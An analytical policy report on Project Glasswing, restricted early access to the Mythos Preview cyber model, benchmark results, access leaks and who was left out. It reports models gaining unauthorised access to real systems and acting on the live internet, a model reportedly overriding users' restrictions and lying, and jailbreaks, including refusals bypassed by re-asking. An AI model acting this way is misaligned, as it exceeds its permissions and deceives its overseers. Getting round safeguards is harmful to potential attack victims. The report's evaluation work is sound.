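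Some of the coverage divided 217 by all 37,966 findings, which makes the programme look worse than it is. Most of those findings are unconfirmed, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck treats about 1,650 duplicates as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

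VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is better supported. Anthropic gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have checked, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. The maintainer of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic this autumn. Of the 34 he had looked into by early November, he decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and was still undecided on nine. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but its maintainer still had to spend time on every false alarm.

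### Why firms can keep up when volunteers can't

The firms and the volunteers work on different code, and the firms have far more resources. Microsoft can move engineers to security work, and more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. An open-source library may depend on a few volunteers who didn't ask for the extra work. Some maintainers told Anthropic in May that they needed it to slow down.

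Anthropic saw the same contrast among its customers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, companies used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, while an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer and the disclosure process.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, describe the problem as one of costs. In their model, the average cost of a flaw that maintainers accept and fix is

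(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

where *G* is the total cost of finding possible flaws, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing fixes, and *T* of reviewing and releasing those fixes. *N* is the number of possible flaws and *s* is the share that turn out to be real. AI has reduced *G* far more than the other costs.

Suppose there are 100 possible flaws and half are real. Finding each possible flaw costs $500 and checking it costs $300, while preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix costs $1,000 per real flaw. Each completed fix then costs $2,600 in total. If a model cuts the cost of finding a possible flaw to $10, the cost of a completed fix falls only to $1,620. If cheaper searching also produces ten times as many possible flaws, people have ten times as much checking and fixing to do.

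Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. The new service lets projects request scans. Willing maintainers learn of flaws sooner, but they have to check the results themselves instead of relying on Anthropic to do it.

AI can write patches too, but someone who knows the code still has to review them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. The test did not include Mythos Preview, and simpler flaws may be easier to patch.

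Firms may have their own backlog of unfixed flaws that the public can't see. VulnCheck reported in June that vendors' security teams were also overwhelmed. Mosk suggests that the gap between what partners found and what they disclosed could reflect limited capacity to fix flaws.

### Would wider access have done better?

Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that did not. This comparison provides little evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had admitted 5,000 organisations in April or sold the model to everyone. More defenders would have found more flaws, but under a general release attackers would also have had the model, and the data include no case in which they did.

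We can't tell from Project Glasswing's results how the average company would have fared. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which already had security teams and established ways of shipping patches. A small supplier of hospital software might have found as many flaws but fixed far fewer.

The evidence suggests that wider early access would have been most useful to firms that maintain their own code and have people to repair it. These firms seem able to turn a better model into finished patches, so admitting more of them early would probably have led to more fixes. For open-source projects run by volunteers, more people searching with Mythos Preview would mostly have lengthened the queue of bugs waiting to be fixed, unless someone also paid for the repairs.

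## How long does a head start last?

A head start ends when somebody outside the programme can do what its members can. Within about three weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, OpenAI had a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on one government test of hacking ability. Attackers probably had to wait longer for a model they could use freely, because American companies put filters on the versions they sold to the public.

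### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

One measure of the gap is ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University and used by CAISI, the US government's testing body. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. At the final stage, the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model, scored 38.1.

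Small differences on this test mean little, because scores for the same model vary. Mosk gives the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4, while CAISI (2026) gives it 24. Mythos Preview's lead of more than 16 points is much larger than that 2.6-point gap. On another test, with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a different skill with The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that GPT-5.5 also attempted. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

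The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The model's scores were still rising when it reached the test's spending limit. Part of any gap between models may therefore depend on budget, and an attacker with an older model could close some of it by spending more.

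### How quickly did other models catch up?

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on the network attack. On AISI's hardest individual tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview had scored 73% on expert tasks in AISI's earlier report, so the 2.8-point difference is too small to show which model was better.

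AISI saw these hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, no company can expect to keep them to itself for long, because any competitor that builds a better programming model will probably get a better hacking model too, even if it doesn't intend to.

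The gap in exploit writing took longer to close. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, seven weeks after the launch, its best public model was still 19 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By late July, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. CAISI tested these models without safeguards, but the versions sold to the public had them. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

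Meanwhile, Anthropic had improved Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had managed. So rivals that matched the April model had not necessarily matched Anthropic's best model.

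Open-weight models matter more for attackers, because anyone can run them without the developer's monitoring. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models.

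The same lag would have put an open model at Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of prediction, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the capability gap when the frontier is moving quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

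Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close on one test sooner than the lag implied. Moonshot released it on 16 July, and the two governments' testers found that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6. But it scored only 32% on ExploitBench and didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reports. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a model that sometimes took over a weakly defended network, though it was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits.

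| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reports that GPT-5.5 has completed the network attack | 30 April | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Opus 4.8, still 19 points behind on ExploitBench | 28 May | 7 weeks |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which completes the network attack once in ten runs | 16 July | 14 weeks |
| CAISI and AISI report leading US models ahead of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score | 23 July | 15 weeks |

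### What will the public version do?

These tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. The public version gives much less help with an attack. In OpenAI's own comparison, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced hacking requests that the specialised version handled for approved users. A criminal with an ordinary account therefore did not catch up with Glasswing's members on the day OpenAI did.

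The length of the head start over criminals therefore depends on the filters as well as rival developers. In February, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so filters can't guarantee a delay of any particular length.

Open-weight models offer even less protection. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the governments' tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models it matched.

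The spread of these abilities has not yet produced an obvious wave of attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The filters may be part of the reason, but attackers may also be slow to change their methods.

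### AISI's hardest network

By December, Mythos Preview's April results no longer showed what the best models could do. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

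| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because the models ran with their safeguards off and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave Astra an advantage at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

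Other tests also point to a large improvement. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation using real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

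A defender's head start with one model therefore does not last into the next generation. A company that used Mythos Preview to clean up its code in April may still have flaws that only a stronger model can find. Members of the early-access programmes get a new head start with each new model they receive, but they also have to search the same code again. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

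### How can access leak?

Some outsiders may not have had to wait. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

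Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems. A security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez concluded that China must already have the model too, but offered no evidence.

The case became public after the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A spy or a criminal would have no reason to do that. Misuse by a vetted member, or by someone with a stolen login, would also look like approved use. The public may never hear about some cases, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that access is secure.

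Companies can reduce this risk by monitoring how members use the model. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data. Not retaining data protects customers' secrets, but it probably leaves investigators with less to examine if the monitoring misses something.

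Honest partners can also cause harm. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities. Nobody had stolen access or meant to misuse it. Every organisation that runs a model without these safeguards needs to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

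Information about a model can leak as well. Fortune first reported Mythos's existence, after a security lapse exposed details about it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Theft of the weights would be far more serious, because Anthropic can't recall a stolen copy of the model the way it can close a stolen account.

### Does adding members make the programme less secure?

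Each new member can protect more software, but it also brings more employees, contractors and logins that an attacker could exploit. The security executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies already had access in April. He thought a leak was bound to happen and that every addition increased the risk.

A simple calculation shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose each member has the same chance *q* of leaking access in a month, independently of the others. With *N* members, the chance of at least one leak in *t* months is

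1 − (1 − *q*)^(*Nt*)

If *q* is 0.1%, a programme with 50 members has a 14% chance of a leak in three months, and one with 200 members has a 45% chance. The value of *q* is invented, and real members differ widely, but small risks from many careful members still add up to a substantial one.

The benefit of adding members grows less evenly, because a large supplier's patches reach far more people than a hospital's do. This is a reason to start with large suppliers and help hospitals through a product such as Claude Security, which doesn't add another group of people who can direct the model.

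A leak also does less harm as other models catch up. In April, someone who got into Mythos Preview had abilities that almost nobody else had. By late July, the same access would have been less valuable, although it could still have provided a way around the filters on public models. The case for a small membership is therefore strongest in the first weeks after a launch, and the developer should admit more defenders as similar models appear elsewhere. A stronger model brings the risk back, so the developer may need to start with a small group again.

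### Weeks or months?

On AISI's network test, Mythos Preview led other companies' models for about three weeks after its launch. On ExploitBench, it led models with public versions for somewhere between seven and fifteen weeks. Partners had already been using it for roughly a month before the launch, so their advantage in capability lasted about two to five months, depending on the test.

It is harder to tell how long the head start over attackers lasted. There was none over the group that reportedly got access on the first day. For exploit writing, the head start over attackers who relied on open-weight models lasted at least fifteen weeks, because Kimi K3 was still far behind in late July. Filters may have held back other attackers for at least as long, but no public test shows when a determined criminal first got equivalent help.

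Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to twelve months, but OpenAI needed less than one. Software companies take about two months on average to repair a flaw, so a three-week head start would be too short for most repairs. Four or five months could be enough to find a flaw, fix it and get many users to install the patch. A programme that spends its first month choosing members or negotiating contracts could lose much of its head start.

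## Who loses by being left out?

Most organisations outside an early-access programme have to wait until the model, or one like it, goes on general sale. In the meantime, a rural hospital mainly goes without the protection the model could offer, while a company whose competitor got in may also lose customers. There is good evidence that many groups had to wait, but little evidence so far that waiting has harmed them, partly because an organisation that suffers an attack can't easily show that a model it never had would have prevented it.

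A paper from Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, names three risks of letting developers choose partners privately. First, a developer that picks partners case by case can leave out whole sectors, because no single company knows all the software that power grids, telephone networks and factories run on. Second, the choice can distort the market. The chosen companies gain an advantage with customers, while those left out can only guess whether the developer thought them unimportant, too risky or not well enough connected. Third, without coordination, developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, which the paper argues can slow repairs.

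Four Comcast employees wrote the paper. Comcast, an American cable and internet company, was not among the partners Anthropic named in April. It would probably qualify under the kind of rules they want, and communications networks come first in their list of systems at risk. Their point about coverage still holds, because Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The open-source backlog supports their point about coordination, because reports arrived much faster than volunteers could deal with them. Their point about markets is harder to test. Banking is the best place to look, because reporters and politicians followed which banks got the model and when.

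### JPMorganChase and the other large banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. From 7 April, it could use the model to look for flaws in its own code and in the open-source software it depends on, which other banks could not yet do. It could also learn how to work with the model, including what it costs to scan a large system, which tasks the model does badly and how many people it takes to check the results.

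Glasswing's terms limited the bank to cybersecurity work, so it could not use Mythos Preview to assess loans or draft contracts. But in June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, and a bank whose staff had spent two months supervising Mythos Preview would have known better what to buy and how to use it. Nobody has measured this commercial advantage, and it may have been small.

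Some large Wall Street banks were left out only briefly. On 10 April, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were among the banks already testing the model. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summoned Wall Street leaders to a meeting that week, and that administration officials were encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for flaws. In a letter of 8 June, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) noted that five banks had indicated they had access, and complained that the banks had not briefed the committee.

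JPMorganChase's head start over its closest rivals therefore lasted days. The bigger gap was between a few very large banks and everyone else. By 24 April banks around the world were scrambling for access, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. The heads of the largest American banks had discussed the model with the Treasury Secretary in person. Small banks relied on their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which approached Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House, and set up a task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states.

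### What small banks lacked

Small banks lacked access to partners' findings as well as to the model. Until the middle of May, Glasswing's confidentiality terms kept those findings inside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that community and regional banks run some of the same software as JPMorganChase and depend on partners like it to pass on what Mythos finds there. The new terms let JPMorganChase do so formally for the first time, almost six weeks after the launch. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for the change, argued that a large organisation with Mythos should be free to warn smaller ones running the same systems. The new terms allow such warnings but don't require them, so a small bank still depends on a competitor choosing to share what it finds.

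Regulators mostly responded by telling banks to prepare. In April, Canada's banking regulator named Mythos in an email to banks' technology chiefs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British finance ministry told firms to take "active steps" against the risks of frontier AI. They warned that firms with weak basic security would become increasingly exposed, but added no new rules. Two weeks later, the European Central Bank told banks to fix their technology faster (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). American regulators had not yet set formal expectations of this kind. Such guidance is useful to small banks, but it doesn't give them tools or the staff to use them.

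Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, thought American regulators were moving in the wrong direction. In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she complained that the Treasury had merely met the heads of big banks and asked Anthropic for access to the model. Two bank regulators had also proposed a rule under which examiners could act on a security weakness only if it was likely to do material financial harm. Warren objected that this is hard to show for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October she was still asking regulators to drop such limits.

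The June executive order lists small banks among the operators that federal agencies should help to get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that ICBA welcomed the order. Despite that headline, the order does not guarantee access, because "where appropriate" leaves the decision to officials. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse set up under the order, could help small banks without giving them a model, by collecting reports of flaws and getting patches to the banks. But the White House's July announcement of the clearinghouse did not explain how companies could join or how sensitive information about flaws would be protected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

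A community bank may not have needed Mythos, because it usually writes little of the software it runs. Most American banks and credit unions rent their core systems, which keep accounts and process payments. The Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* finds that three suppliers, FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry, have a large share of this market. In July FIS announced that it had joined Glasswing and was scanning its systems with Mythos 5. FIS runs core banking for thousands of institutions, so one repair by FIS could protect more small banks than giving a few hundred of them the model. But the announcement contained no figures for flaws found or fixed, and neither Fiserv nor Jack Henry was among Anthropic's named partners.

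### Rural hospitals and local utilities

Hospitals and utilities depend on suppliers too, but many have even fewer people to install what the suppliers send. Many water utilities lack the money and security staff that larger infrastructure operators have, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). In *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Tisdale (2026) argued that threats affect small water systems most and that the design of a federal cybersecurity grant programme excludes rural ones.

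Attackers already target such utilities. Strategic Partnerships' *Texas water utility cybersecurity pilot* reports that a recent campaign, which American officials linked to Iran, targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in 12 states. Such attacks can change how much water flows and cause flooding or sewage backups. The campaign is evidence that utilities are in danger, but not that exclusion from early access harmed them. A utility with no security staff would have had nobody to run Mythos or judge its findings.

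The government's promise to these operators has depended on a weakened agency. The executive order published in the Federal Register gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 30 days to issue directives and guidance on access. But CISA lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025, according to Warren's letter. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA was also missing from the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

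Federal help has so far come through pilot projects. The first, Project Watershed 250, covers water utilities. It began in Texas on 31 August and is due to run for six months. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* describes it as combining federal help, private technology and the utilities' own expertise. Companies provide security and AI tools for free. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* names 13 of them, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Utilities may therefore benefit from Glasswing's members without joining it.

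Project Lifeline 250, a similar project for rural hospitals, followed in late October. Geller (2026) describes it in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* as a pilot that could provide lessons for the whole country, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* that it covers South Carolina. Hospitals in other states have to wait for the results, and by then the head start from any model released in 2026 will probably be over.

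Free help doesn't reach everyone who could use it, either. In 2024 the White House arranged free and cheap security services for about 1,800 small and rural hospitals. By September only around 350 of them, or 19%, were using the services, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). Take-up can improve with time, and AHA's *Microsoft Plan to Help Rural Care Facilities Improve Cybersecurity Gains Traction* (2025) reports that more than 700 rural hospitals had joined Microsoft's programme by July 2025. But if hospitals take a year or more to accept free training and security assessments, letting them apply for Mythos would help few of them within a few months.

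### Open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers could apply to Anthropic for access from the start, but many still had none in June, when Anthropic listed maintainers of critical projects among its priorities for later expansion. Meanwhile, better-equipped organisations were using the model to search their code for flaws. The maintainers received the reports but often could not use the same model to check them, look for related flaws or test a patch.

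The evidence of harm is stronger for software maintainers than for hospitals or banks, because the backlog of reported flaws is public. But that backlog comes mostly from a shortage of reviewers, so a maintainer who is already behind needs paid colleagues more than access to Mythos.

Glasswing's confidentiality terms may have made matters worse in the spring. The new terms allowed partners to share their findings with open-source maintainers, among others, which suggests that the old terms had restricted this. Nobody has published how many reports the old terms delayed, if any. Anthropic was also reporting flaws directly to maintainers during those weeks, so they still received some reports.

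### Competitors and smaller AI developers

Security companies have the most obvious commercial complaint. Palo Alto Networks normally publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities in its products a month. On 13 May it published 26, covering 75 separate defects, and said attackers had not exploited any of them. A competitor that, unlike Palo Alto, did not have Mythos Preview may have had just as many defects but lacked an equally good way to find them. Its customers would have been less safe, and its salespeople would have had to explain why a rival had the model.

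It is much harder to show that this affected sales. A supplier that suddenly admits to 75 defects may even put customers off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks, and security companies could apply to have it refuse fewer of their requests. The best evidence of a commercial advantage is indirect. Companies lobbied hard to get in, and RUSI judges that being named a "trusted partner" can be commercially valuable, especially to a company that wants government contracts. Independent bug hunters also lost a little. Mosk found that those who had specialised in the chosen firms' code moved much of their work elsewhere.

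Smaller AI developers face a different problem, because they build models themselves and would need to know how the government will review them. Most of them did not see the White House's preview of its unpublished August framework. According to Stan, a coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is asking for the framework's release. Small developers that haven't read the rules have to guess whether their models will pass the threshold and how long a review might take, so they can't plan a launch around the rules as a large developer that has read them can.

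When Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which favours light regulation, approved of its voluntary approach but warned that the reviews could turn into gatekeeping that benefits established companies. So far the complaint is mainly about unequal information. The framework doesn't cover open models, so many small developers may not need it yet, and there is no well-documented case of it delaying one of their products.

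### Other countries

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in April have their headquarters in the United States. An opinion piece in UN Today objected that a private company had chosen them with no international oversight. Governments elsewhere had to rely on American suppliers for repairs or ask Anthropic for access, as even the US Treasury did.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview. Officials learned how dangerous the model was, but the testing did not let British hospitals scan their own systems with it. Regulators in Britain and the European Union discussed the model with bank bosses, but access was still limited in May, according to S&P Global. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, which it did not name, and said it intended to go much further. Most countries were still left without a member. Chinese firms remained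 barred, which also affects people elsewhere who use their routers and laptops.

Foreign partners had little control over their access. After the June export directive cut off access to Mythos 5, American officials restored it first to organisations in the United States. A foreign partner could therefore meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still lose the model because of its nationality. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

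RUSI argues that the cut-off strengthened the case for home-grown AI. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, with plans for European AI tools and more computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, before Mythos Preview came out. These projects take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the June directive can't have started them, but it gave their supporters a concrete example of the risk of relying on foreign AI.

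The US government can't switch off another country's national model, but such a model won't necessarily replace Mythos. It may handle Spanish or Indonesian well and still be poor at finding browser flaws, and a country would need a great deal of money and computing power to match the best American models.

Open-weight models have the same advantage at a much lower price, and many of the best are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. It expects more countries to turn to such models if the United States keeps treating access as a matter of national security. For cyber defence, open-weight models are a poor substitute for early access, because criminals can download them on the same day as governments.

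### Would wider access have made them safer?

Keeping the list short may have protected many of the people it left out. Anyone who installed Mozilla's April update to Firefox received its fixes without being on the list. The same is true of Palo Alto Networks' customers, and will be true of the banks that rent FIS's systems if FIS finds and repairs flaws in them. An outside organisation that maintains no code could hardly have produced these fixes, even with the model.

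General release would also have given the model to attackers. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, and in June the company still had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a model like this. The weakest defenders would probably have suffered most. A large bank could have started using an openly available Mythos within days, while a rural hospital would have gained little from it and faced criminals who had it too. Hospitals and small utilities therefore have a convincing reason to prefer a restricted release to an open one.

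The argument is less convincing for organisations that use software no partner maintains, such as a program written for one utility or a product from a small medical supplier. They faced the same attackers as everyone else but received fewer fixes.

Even if the danger from attackers justifies a short list, it doesn't settle who should be on it. Anthropic could have kept the programme the same size and admitted a supplier of core banking systems before a fifth Wall Street bank. (FIS, one such supplier, announced only in July that it had joined, so it may already have been one of the unnamed partners in April.) Safety also didn't require terms that limited what partners could tell regulators. Spreading the details of an unpatched flaw is risky, but regulators routinely handle confidential information. A small bank can act on a warning to update or disconnect a product without knowing how the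 exploit works.

Repairs to shared software don't help a security company that loses a contract to a Glasswing member, or an AI developer that can't read the rules for its own launch. They partly help other countries. A patch from Microsoft protects a hospital in Lyon as well as one in Ohio, but it doesn't assure the French government that French defenders will have the next model when they need it.

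## What can outsiders find out about a model they cannot use?

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about what a withheld model can do, but much less about whether its developer was right to withhold it. Customers can test a company's claims about a model on the first day it is sold, but a company that withholds a model as too dangerous controls most of the evidence of the danger. Some of this control is unavoidable, because the more dangerous a model is, the less its developer can safely show. Anthropic, for example, could not responsibly publish exploits for flaws that nobody had fixed, and until it reveals the details behind the hashes it published in April, nobody else can judge how serious those flaws were.

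### What the public gets instead

The developer's safety report usually gives the fullest account of a new model. The people who write it know the model best, but they work for the company that sells it. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and on jailbreak testing by internal and external testers. Customers can try to jailbreak the public version, but they can't repeat those tests.

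A careful reader can learn unflattering things about a model from its developer's report, but only about what the company chose to measure and publish. When only customers approved by the White House could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the blogger Zvi had to judge it from OpenAI's report. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi concluded that the model tended to override users' restrictions and to lie. Zvi also doubted that Sol's 92% to 88% lead over Mythos on one test of command-line work meant it was better overall.

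Partners' accounts are useful when they come with something others can check. Anyone can inspect the fixes Mozilla made to Firefox, for example. But the developer chooses its partners, and they usually want to keep their access. Until May, Glasswing's terms also limited what they could reveal.

Outsiders also can't always tell which version of a model an account describes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the UK's AISI had tested a newer and stronger version of Mythos Preview only a month after the launch. Both versions had the same name, so a partner's results from May might not match a test from April.

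### Who tests a model before release?

AISI offers the public its best check on claims about models' hacking skill. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with older ones. Developers also give AISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards, such as those it used for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Testing these versions measures how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

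AISI has had more trouble testing the safeguards themselves. In April, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no rule required it to wait for AISI.

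CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tests models before release, but the public knows less about how much time it gets for testing and what it may publish. In June, the public learned that CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards, but only from Anthropic, the company they were assessing.

Private evaluators get access by agreement with each developer. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has been unusually open about its terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally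 have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval condition for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

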